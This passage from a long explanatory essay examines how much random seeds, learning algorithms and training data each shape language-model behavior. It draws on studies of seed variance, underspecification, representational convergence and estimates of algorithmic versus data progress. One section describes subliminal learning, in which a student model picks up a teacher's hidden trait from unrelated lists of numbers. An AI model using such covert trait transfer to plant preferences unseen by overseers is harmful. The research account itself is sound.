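Later work compared the weights of the 100 models. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did relatively well on this kind of example lie in one basin of the loss and those that failed lie in another. A basin is a region of weights one can cross without the loss rising much. The paper describes the first group as using syntax and the second as nearly ignoring word order. If that is right, chance determined which of the two methods a model learned, even though the data, architecture, optimizer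 and nearly all the starting weights were the same.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training setup underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. These models may still behave very differently on data from other sources, and the usual test gives an engineer no reason to prefer one of them.

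D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the data makes unavoidable. In one case they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped to predict the labels, so any model that did as well as possible on that data had to use them, and retraining with another seed would not help. In an underspecified setup, a good model may do just as well on the training data as a bad one, and the seed can determine which one the engineer gets.

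D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then gave them stress tests. Some tests compared accuracy across groups of people, some used altered or differently collected inputs, and some changed a single detail of an input to see whether the output changed as it should. If all the models fail in the same way, the cause is probably something they share, which could be the data or the learning algorithm. If only some fail, the data and the learning algorithm together did not determine whether a model would fail. The researchers found such differences between models in every application they tested, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

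This pattern fits the cross-entropy argument, which predicts agreement only on the kinds of input that the training data contains.

### Fifty language models trained from scratch

The BERT runs all started from the same trained model, so they can't show how much chance matters when training starts from scratch. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied this by training 45 small language models from the Pythia family and adding five existing ones, which gave them ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each of the 50 runs took 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined the starting weights and how the program shuffled documents and packed them into training sequences.

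Average accuracy was much the same for every seed of a given size, with two exceptions. The phases of training also occurred at similar times. Models began to do better than chance after about 1,000 steps, and most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 100,000. Simple classifiers trained to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal vectors worked about equally well for every seed.

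Individual answers agreed less. The researchers compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the same-sized model trained with seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If there are four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

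By the same formula, the BERT models had a κ of about 0.9 on their standard test, assuming they used the three labels equally often. The comparison is rough, because the BERT models shared almost all their starting weights and had trained specifically for their task. The Pythia models had trained on general text and were weak at exam questions, so some of their disagreement may come from guessing. Still, models with similar average scores often gave different answers, even to ordinary questions.

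The two exceptions were both among the ten largest models. Their loss jumped during training and their accuracy dropped. Statistics of their weights, such as the average size and the variance, had begun to deviate from those of the other runs long before the scores did. Two failures in 50 runs don't contradict Betker, who could say that these models didn't train successfully. But their training data differed from that of the other eight models that size only in the order and packing of the text.

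### Do networks converge on the inside?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks become more alike internally as they improve, even when they train on different data, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger models recover more of the reality behind them.

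A representation in this sense is the vector that a network computes for an input at some layer. Vectors from two networks can have different lengths and no common coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compare neighborhoods instead. For every input i, they find the k inputs whose vectors are closest in model A and the k that are closest in model B. The score is the average share of neighbors that the models have in common:

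score = average over i of (number of shared neighbors of i) / k

They first applied this to 78 vision models with various architectures, losses and training datasets. The models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The score measured whether images that are close together have captions that are close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it resembled the vision models.

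The highest scores were only about 0.16, however, which means that two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbors of each input. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on a set of 1,024 pairs, so the similarity is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons for different networks to converge on similar representations. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

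They also prove a result for an idealized case. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, reaches its lowest loss when the similarity of two vectors is

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If snow and skis each appear in 1% of scenes and together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm about 2.3. Two models that observe the same events, one through photographs and one through text, would learn the same similarities. The proof assumes that every observation identifies its event completely, which real captions don't. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did make language models more similar to vision models.

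The hypothesis only partly supports Betker's view. If it is correct, successful models do converge, but they converge even when their datasets differ. A model's identity would then depend less on its particular dataset than Betker thinks, because every sufficiently broad dataset would lead to nearly the same representation.

### New measurements in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some of the measured convergence is an artifact of model size. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), resembles a correlation between two complete tables of similarities between inputs. When the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated representations. In their comparison, some vectors had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. Researchers also usually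 report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models, which have more pairs to search, get higher scores by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, repeated the whole search many times and noted the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

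or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.40 with τ = 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and language model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly place the same inputs close together, but they found little evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs converges.

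Even the agreement on neighbors depends on how many inputs there are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the set from 1,024 inputs to millions, and the agreement between vision and language models on a small, fixed number of neighbors dropped. A small set may contain just one other picture of a dog on a beach, and it will be the nearest neighbor in both models. A set of millions contains many, and the nearest ones can differ between the models. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the set, at 1% of the inputs. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, stayed stable in either case.

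*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because shared neighbors are a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that uses them. The researchers therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. They connected all inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that the two trees shared. This agreement also rose with model size. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match closely as well, the similarity became much weaker and the upward trend flattened.

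Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute most of these disagreements to some measures being stricter than others. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on all neighbors, but they can agree on neighbors without agreeing on distances. Shi and colleagues also question both of the earlier conclusions. About 88% of the links shared by two trees connected an input to its nearest neighbor, so the supposedly global measure mostly captured local similarity. The correction that Gröger and colleagues applied can also remove a real trend, because the best match score expected by chance depends on the models compared. At fixed layers, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question.

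### Why similar vectors don't imply the same algorithm

None of these measures covers what a network does with its vectors. The AND and OR units described at the beginning receive the same two numbers, so comparing their inputs would show perfect similarity, even though the units compute different functions. The fifty Pythia models are a less artificial example. The same linguistic information was about equally easy to read from their vectors, whatever the seed, but their answers agreed only moderately. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection to the Platonic hypothesis, that a high similarity score may reflect accidental correlations and so doesn't establish that two models represent the same thing.

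Nor does the same behavior require similar vectors. Suppose a network's last layer multiplies a vector h by a matrix W. If another network has the vector Mh, where M is any invertible matrix, its last layer can undo the change:

(W M⁻¹)(M h) = W h

The two networks' outputs always match. But if M makes the first coordinate ten times as large, distances between points change, and often their nearest neighbors do too. For example, (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2), but M moves it to (10, 0), which is farther away.

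Shi and colleagues studied this freedom in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that encodes its input as a vector and reconstructs the input from that vector. They proved that the training procedure determines M, and therefore whether the distances agree between runs. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in this model, but several predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Similarity between repeated runs can therefore come from the learning algorithm as much as from the data.

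### When training erases its starting point

Another way to test convergence is to change the starting weights deliberately and see whether training removes the difference. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) did this for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 by multiplying the random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. They averaged the results over ten seeds for each factor. The scale of the starting weights is part of the learning algorithm, so this experiment varies the algorithm as well as the random seed.

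The table shows how much the average accuracy on new images varied between starting scales for a nine-layer network. Each batch had 128 images.

| Training setup | Difference between best and worst scale, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on random batches, low learning rate, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 |
| The same, with 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| Adam, low learning rate, 300 passes | 4.3 |
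| Muon, low learning rate, 300 passes | 4.0 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate ten times as high, penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned standard setup | 0.0 |

In the first setup, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images from the same collection fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. So networks trained on the same data to nearly the same training accuracy can still disagree, even on typical inputs, and training almost 17 times as long did not help.

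Das and colleagues explain the memory with a network that has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. If the correct output equals the input, any weights with ab = 1 fit perfectly. With very small steps, gradient descent never changes a² − b², so a run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), and a run that starts at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49). Both compute the same function, but their final weights still depend on where they started. In larger networks, such differences can affect the outputs.

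Several parts of ordinary training erase these differences, at speeds that depend on the number of steps K, the learning rate η, the batch size B and the strength λ of the penalty on large weights:

| What erases the starting point | Total effect grows with |
|---|---|
| Randomness and finite step size in gradient descent | K × η² / B |
| Penalty on large weights | K × η × λ |
| Separate scaling of each weight's step, as in Adam | K × η |

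For the first setup in the experiment, the value in the first row is only about 0.0007, and 5,000 passes raise it to 0.012. With a learning rate ten times as high and batches of 16 images, the value is about 4.7, and the difference between starting scales drops to 9.7 points. The formulas come from simplified networks, and Das and colleagues use them to organize their results but don't claim that the formulas hold exactly.

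The well-tuned setup also had the highest accuracy, 94.2%. This supports a modest version of Betker's claim, that the starting scale stops mattering once engineers train a network well. But the data was the same throughout, so it was the learning algorithm that removed the effect of the starting scale. The networks may also have given different answers despite their equal average accuracy, and the study covers only one family of networks on small images.

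### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

The starting point can also matter when one language model trains on another's output. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a setup in which a prompt gives one model, the teacher, a trait such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then generates unrelated text, such as continuations of the sequence "845, 778, 982", and researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers. Although the numbers contain no reference to cats, the student sometimes acquires the trait and may answer a question about its favorite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

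Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. It occurred when the teacher and student were fine-tuned from the same base model or from closely matched ones.

A model with two weights shows how a shared start can have this effect. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the "trait" be the output for the input (1, 0). The teacher starts with weights (1, 1). Training on the trait changes them to (2, 1), which raises the teacher's output for (1, 0) from 1 to 2. Two students then train only on the input (1, 2), for which the trained teacher outputs 4.

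| Student | Starting weights | Final weights | Output for (1, 0) before | Output for (1, 0) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | (1, 1) | (1.2, 1.4) | 1 | 1.2 |
| Different start | (1, 2) | (0.8, 1.6) | 1 | 0.8 |

Both students train on identical data and learn to match it perfectly, but the first moves toward the teacher's trait and the second away from it. For a student with the teacher's starting weights, training on any single input (x₁, x₂) raises the trait output by x₁² / (x₁² + x₂²), which is never negative. A student that starts elsewhere has other differences from the teacher to correct, and these corrections can outweigh the movement toward the trait. Large networks aren't linear, so the example shows a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it operates in GPT-4o.

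The trait comes from the combination of the training data and the student's starting weights. The student trained from the matching base model would not have acquired the trait from ordinary numbers, but a student with different starting weights may not acquire it even from the same numbers. Someone who looked only at the first student would miss the role of the starting weights. It makes no sense to ask what share of the effect belongs to the data and what share to the weights, just as one can't divide the area of a rectangle between its length and its width.

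Defenders of the data view can reply that a base model is mostly a product of earlier training data. If two base models were trained on different text, the difference between the students may come from that text. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using base models trained on the same text with different random seeds, such as the PolyPythias models.

The fine-tuning method may also matter. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. If this is correct, training the same base model on the same numbers could give different results depending on the fine-tuning method, and the learning algorithm would partly determine what the student does.

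### Whether larger models agree more

Larger models might agree more often, because they usually train on more varied data and come closer to the lowest possible loss. The vision models that Huh and colleagues compared became more similar as they became more capable, but the evidence from repeated runs is mixed.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, which were trained to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. The error rate had a standard deviation between runs of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Some of this variation arises only because the test set is limited and happens to suit some runs better than others. Without that part, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. The larger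 BERT was known to be unstable in fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to current models, but size alone didn't make the runs more alike. In PolyPythias, too, both failed runs occurred at the largest size.

More varied training data probably makes repeated runs agree more, because it leaves fewer inputs on which the model's behavior depends on chance. If BERT's fine-tuning data had contained thousands of sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, the 100 models would likely have agreed on such pairs. For large models trained on much of the web, fewer prompts are out of distribution, so repeated runs differ less in everyday use. Two such models could still disagree on unusual inputs.

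Direct evidence for large language models would require several complete training runs, which are expensive. The largest models trained repeatedly have 410 million weights in PolyPythias and 1 billion in DataDecide. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights and different seeds, but that team had not released the copies saved during training. Testing those ten models on ordinary and unusual inputs would show whether larger models agree more on unusual inputs or only score higher on average.

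## How much of the progress in language models came from data

Between 2019 and 2025, developers trained newer language models on better text, with better architectures and optimizers, and usually with far more computation. Researchers can estimate how much of the improvement came from the extra computation, but they disagree about how much of the rest came from data.

### What "algorithmic progress" measures

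Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. They express an improvement as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given score. If an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach that score and a new one needs 10^19, the multiplier is 10.

Most estimates of progress in language models come from comparing published models, not from experiments. Researchers use each model's release date, score and training computation to calculate how quickly the computation needed for a given score has fallen. They call this fall "algorithmic progress". The calculation can't distinguish a better optimizer from a better collection of text, because either one lets a model reach the same score with less computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues,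 2025) explicitly defines a training algorithm as everything except compute, which includes the training data.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In a 2026 review for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho calls "algorithmic progress" a misnomer and prefers "software progress", which covers better algorithms and better data. His best guess is that software progress now cuts the necessary computation about tenfold per year, though he considers twofold to fiftyfold plausible. At a tenfold rate, the necessary computation would have fallen by a factor of nearly a million in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the modest differences between their architectures could explain this. He suggests that better data explains part of it, and that some improvements save more computation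 in larger training runs.

How much of the total progress could come from data also depends on how progress is measured. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that the 2024 estimate used the models' loss on a fixed collection of text. He thinks better training data lowers that loss only slightly but can greatly raise scores on exam questions.

### Millidge's argument

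In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He believes that data accounts for most of what they had been calling algorithmic progress in recent years. His main example is a pair of open models, Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test models on. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that prepare training data. Each took in around a billion dollars a year, much of it apparently from AI developers.

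The Qwen3 example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a larger dataset usually means more computation, and Millidge doesn't separate the two. He also concedes that he is arguing from experience rather than detailed measurements. In his account, part of the improvement is specific to the tests. Qwen3 trained on large amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages and would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better, but the scores don't show this because nobody tests for it.

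Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, predicted the test scores of 92 open models from their size and the number of training tokens. Adding information about architecture and the mix of training text reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the test, so these details matter beyond scale. But comparing published models can't show how much each change would have achieved by itself, because developers who improve their data tend to improve their architecture too.

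Millidge proposed an experiment to measure how much of the progress came from data. Researchers would combine an architecture and training method from either 2022 or 2025 with data from either year, and train all four combinations with the same amount of computation. He expected the data to make most of the difference.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a larger version of this experiment in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published model recipe, meaning an architecture with its optimizer and training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which developers selected from a much larger web crawl with a trained filter.

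Patel and Han trained the models from scratch with budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they varied the size of the network to find the best way to divide computation between more weights and more text. All models divided text into tokens in the same way and processed 2,048 tokens at a time. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so the researchers compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

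Patel and Han found that, with a budget of 10^19 FLOP, improving the datasets gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 and improving the recipes gave one of 3.7. They also measured the gain from changing both.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 | about 15 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 1.87 | about 44 |

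The value of 15 is the yearly rate compounded over six years (1.57^6). With the reported margin of error of one standard deviation either way, it could be from 11 to 20, which is still far below 44.

This seems to conflict with another of their findings, that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. That finding comes from a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, to which Patel and Han fitted the formula

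score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

The formula accounted for 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% is chance and interactions, where a dataset helps some recipes more than others. So "independent" means that a better dataset adds roughly the same number of points with any recipe.

Converting points into compute multipliers requires knowing how many points extra computation adds. Suppose that ten times the computation always adds 10 points. Multipliers of 12 and 3.7 then add 10.8 and 5.7 points, for a total of 16.5, which corresponds to a multiplier of 44. The measured multiplier of 15 corresponds to only 11.8 points. So either extra computation adds different numbers of points for different combinations of recipe and dataset, or the newest recipe and the newest dataset together gain less than the formula predicts. Noise may also contribute. Patel and Han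 use the measured joint rate, but they don't explain why it is so far below the product.

### What the grid leaves out

Patel and Han's compute budgets were tiny by industry standards. For their estimates of progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues use a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which follows the trend among notable models and is 1,300 times Patel and Han's maximum. Each cell of the grid contains a single run, so chance affects it more than it affects the multipliers, for which Patel and Han trained at least three models per point. DataDecide found that scores can vary by a couple of points between seeds. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, and they warn that the uncertainty in the recipe multipliers is larger than their error bars suggest.

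The choice of tests matters too. The Pile, a dataset from 2020, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It contains research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, which help little with English multiple-choice questions. A test of programming would probably have ranked the two differently.

The experiment covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out text written by experts or generated by other models, as well as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the last two years. Some of the improvements in recipes were meant to keep training stable in very large networks or reduce memory use, rather than save computation, and a small experiment doesn't measure those benefits.

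Patel and Han think better data may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good text. Strict filtering can even make a large model worse, because it may leave so little text that the model has to read it dozens of times.

There is also a reason to expect the opposite for the oldest dataset, OpenWebText, which is too small for large training runs. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, and training takes about 6 FLOP per weight and token. With 10^19 FLOP, one can therefore train a network with 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than the roughly 9 billion in OpenWebText. With 10^22 FLOP, the same rule requires about 180 billion tokens, so the model would have to go through OpenWebText 20 times. The newer datasets would still provide fresh text, which would give them an advantage through their size alone.

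### Gains that grow with scale

The recipe multiplier of 3.7 could also change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared modern transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were the standard choice for text before transformers. They trained both kinds on the same web text at many sizes and fitted the curve

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is the computation, 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest possible loss, and A and α differ between architectures. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, so the transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows. To match a transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The compute multiplier therefore grows roughly as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in computation makes it about 2.4 times as large, although nobody has changed either architecture.

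At around 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested had a combined multiplier of only 7.9. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the total was about 3,360:

| Improvement | Compute multiplier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better split between network size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| All other tested improvements | 2.6 |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale. They make up 88% of the total when the logarithms of the multipliers are added.

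The second row shows how hard it can be to separate data from algorithms. Under an influential rule from 2020, an engineer with ten times the computation would make the network 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under Chinchilla scaling, the rule that replaced it in 2022, the engineer would make the network 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues count the correction as algorithmic, but it consists of training smaller networks on more data.

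These results don't contradict Patel and Han, whose comparison starts with GPT-2, after language models had moved to transformers. The extrapolation is very uncertain. None of the transformers had more than 29 million weights, and the researchers extended their curves across about five orders of magnitude. Even with the curve held fixed at its measured value at 10^16 FLOP, a 25% smaller difference between the two exponents would reduce the total from 3,360 to 485, and a 25% larger difference would increase it to 35,860.

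Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate of 22,000, and they list better data as one possible reason, along with errors in the exponents, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and improvements they didn't test. Fogelson, a co-author, has since clarified that they don't claim data must explain the gap. For evidence on data, they cite DataComp-LM, which claims roughly a tenfold gain for its best dataset, while most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

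Their experiments do show that separate gains can overlap within the learning algorithm. When they undid four modern changes to the transformer one at a time, the individual losses in efficiency multiplied to a factor of 3.55. Undoing all four at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit. The shortfall in Patel and Han's joint multiplier may have a similar cause, if old recipes suit old data better than new data.

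When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, a modern type that uses only part of its weights for each token. The efficiency of this series relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a factor of two. Byrnes considers it misleading to describe the 63% growth as continuing algorithmic progress, since only the amount of computation changes from year to year.

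He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have a combined multiplier of about ten at most, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a factor of about 600. Byrnes divides it as follows:

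6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (more efficient software) × 8 (data) = 600

The numbers are guesses that he chose to fit the total, and he says he has no experience in training language models. In his estimate, data contributed more than the learning algorithm, as it did in Patel and Han's experiment, but by a smaller margin.

Ho thinks that data and gains from scale both matter, but he isn't sure that either can account for the highest estimates of the rate of progress. He thinks data better explains the progress in the year before his review, when models improved although training computation grew little.

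### Where synthetic data belongs

Many recent models train partly on synthetic data, text that another model has written. Some learn by distillation from a larger model. Estimates of how much progress came from data can change considerably depending on whether the resulting gains are counted as progress in data or in algorithms.

Millidge counts synthetic data as data and considers it a large part of what has improved. Byrnes counts both synthetic data and distillation as data, and he thinks distillation is the main reason that running a model of a given quality has become cheaper. Ho also discusses both as better data. Patel and Han left synthetic data out of their experiment. Gundlach and colleagues tested neither technique, but under their definition, any computation that either saved would count as algorithmic progress.

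A reader of Byrnes's post objected that synthetic data should count as progress in algorithms, because better algorithms produce it. The reader's example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that trained on games it had played against itself. Nobody had collected better games for it, so it would be odd to credit its success to progress in data.

Synthetic text can be classified as data or as an algorithmic improvement, depending on the question. In the equation weights = L(data, seed), the data is whatever text enters training, regardless of who or what wrote it, so synthetic text can count as data when explaining why one trained model differs from another. Someone asking what kind of research led to the improvement may prefer to call it algorithmic. Filtering can also be classified either way, because the filters used to build the best public datasets are themselves trained models.

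Distillation also makes efficiency gains hard to measure, because the result depends on whether one counts the computation used to train the original model. Ho cites DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT that kept 97% of its capabilities and took 3% of the computation to train. Counting only the small model gives a compute multiplier of about 33. But the copy could not exist without BERT, and including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of the original computation. The choice matters less when developers distill one large model many times, because they can divide the computation used to train it among all the copies.

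### When credit can be divided

Even with perfect measurements and agreed categories, "how much came from data" may not have a single answer. Suppose that researchers train four models and get these scores:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 30 |
| New model | 20 | 60 |

The total gain is 50 points. New data alone adds 20 points and the new model alone adds 10, while the remaining 20 appear only when both are new. Whichever change comes second gets credit for those 20 points, so data would have received 40% of the credit if the developers had changed it first and 80% if they had changed it second.

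Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value in game theory does, gives data 30 points. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it is a convention. No measurement could show that the 20 points that depend on the order belong half to the data and half to the model.

Each change has a well-defined share of the progress when its effect is the same whether or not the other change has been made. Whether this is true can depend on the scale. In the example, the new data always triples the score and the new model always doubles it, so each adds a fixed amount on a logarithmic scale. Data's share on that scale is log 3 / log 6, or 61%, whichever change comes first.

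With Patel and Han's multipliers, the share of progress credited to data depends on which change is made first. Changing the data first gives a multiplier of 12.0, and the new recipe then adds a factor of only about 1.25 to reach 15. If the recipe changes first, it contributes 3.7 and data adds a factor of about 4.1. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is 92% in the first order and 52% in the second. Data contributes more in both cases, but only slightly more in the second.

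The 88% from the grid doesn't remove this ambiguity. In the four-score example, a formula that adds a data effect and a model effect predicts 5, 35, 25 and 55 instead of 10, 30, 20 and 60. That formula accounts for 93% of the variance in the scores, but data's share of the gain still doubles when the order of the two changes is reversed.

Geneticists had the same problem with genes and environment. Lewontin gave the example of two men building a wall in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more.

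Researchers often divide the variation between cases instead, asking, for example, how much of the difference in height between people goes with differences in genes. Lewontin objected that the result describes only the population studied. In a population where everyone has nearly the same diet, diet explains almost none of the variation in height, even if a famine would stunt everyone.

The same applies to Patel and Han's grid. If they had chosen seven similar datasets from 2025, data would have explained little of the variance in scores, although a model trained on random text would still have failed. Lewontin accepted an exception when the effects of two causes simply add up under all conditions, because the differences they make are then the same in every population. But he warned that a small interaction within a narrow range of conditions doesn't prove this, because interactions may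 be much larger outside that range. For language models, the obvious place to look for such interactions is at training budgets a thousand times larger. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), a paper in the philosophy of biology, also argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring the importance of causes.

### Better scores and different behavior

Even if data is responsible for most of the progress, that doesn't prove Betker's claim that the dataset determines a model's behavior, because a compute multiplier measures how much an improvement reduces the compute needed to reach a score, and two models with the same score can behave differently. The stock forecasts that Cortesi and colleagues studied had nearly the same average error with different optimizers, so by that measure the choice of optimizer would have seemed to make almost no difference, yet it changed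 the individual predictions. In OlmPool, small changes to the architecture had little effect on short tests but a large effect on long documents.

A new optimizer that reaches the same weights in half the time has a multiplier of 2 but no effect on the network's behavior.

Differences in scores don't reflect the effect of features that all the models share. Every recipe in the grid is a transformer, so attention contributes nothing to these differences, however much the models depend on it. Likewise, every dataset is largely English text, so the differences don't show how much that text contributes to the models' ability to answer questions in English.

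Patel and Han's 49 models could still help test whether models that share a dataset agree more often than models that share a recipe, as Betker's claim implies. But the grid has only one seed for each combination, so researchers would first have to train more models to know how much disagreement comes from chance.
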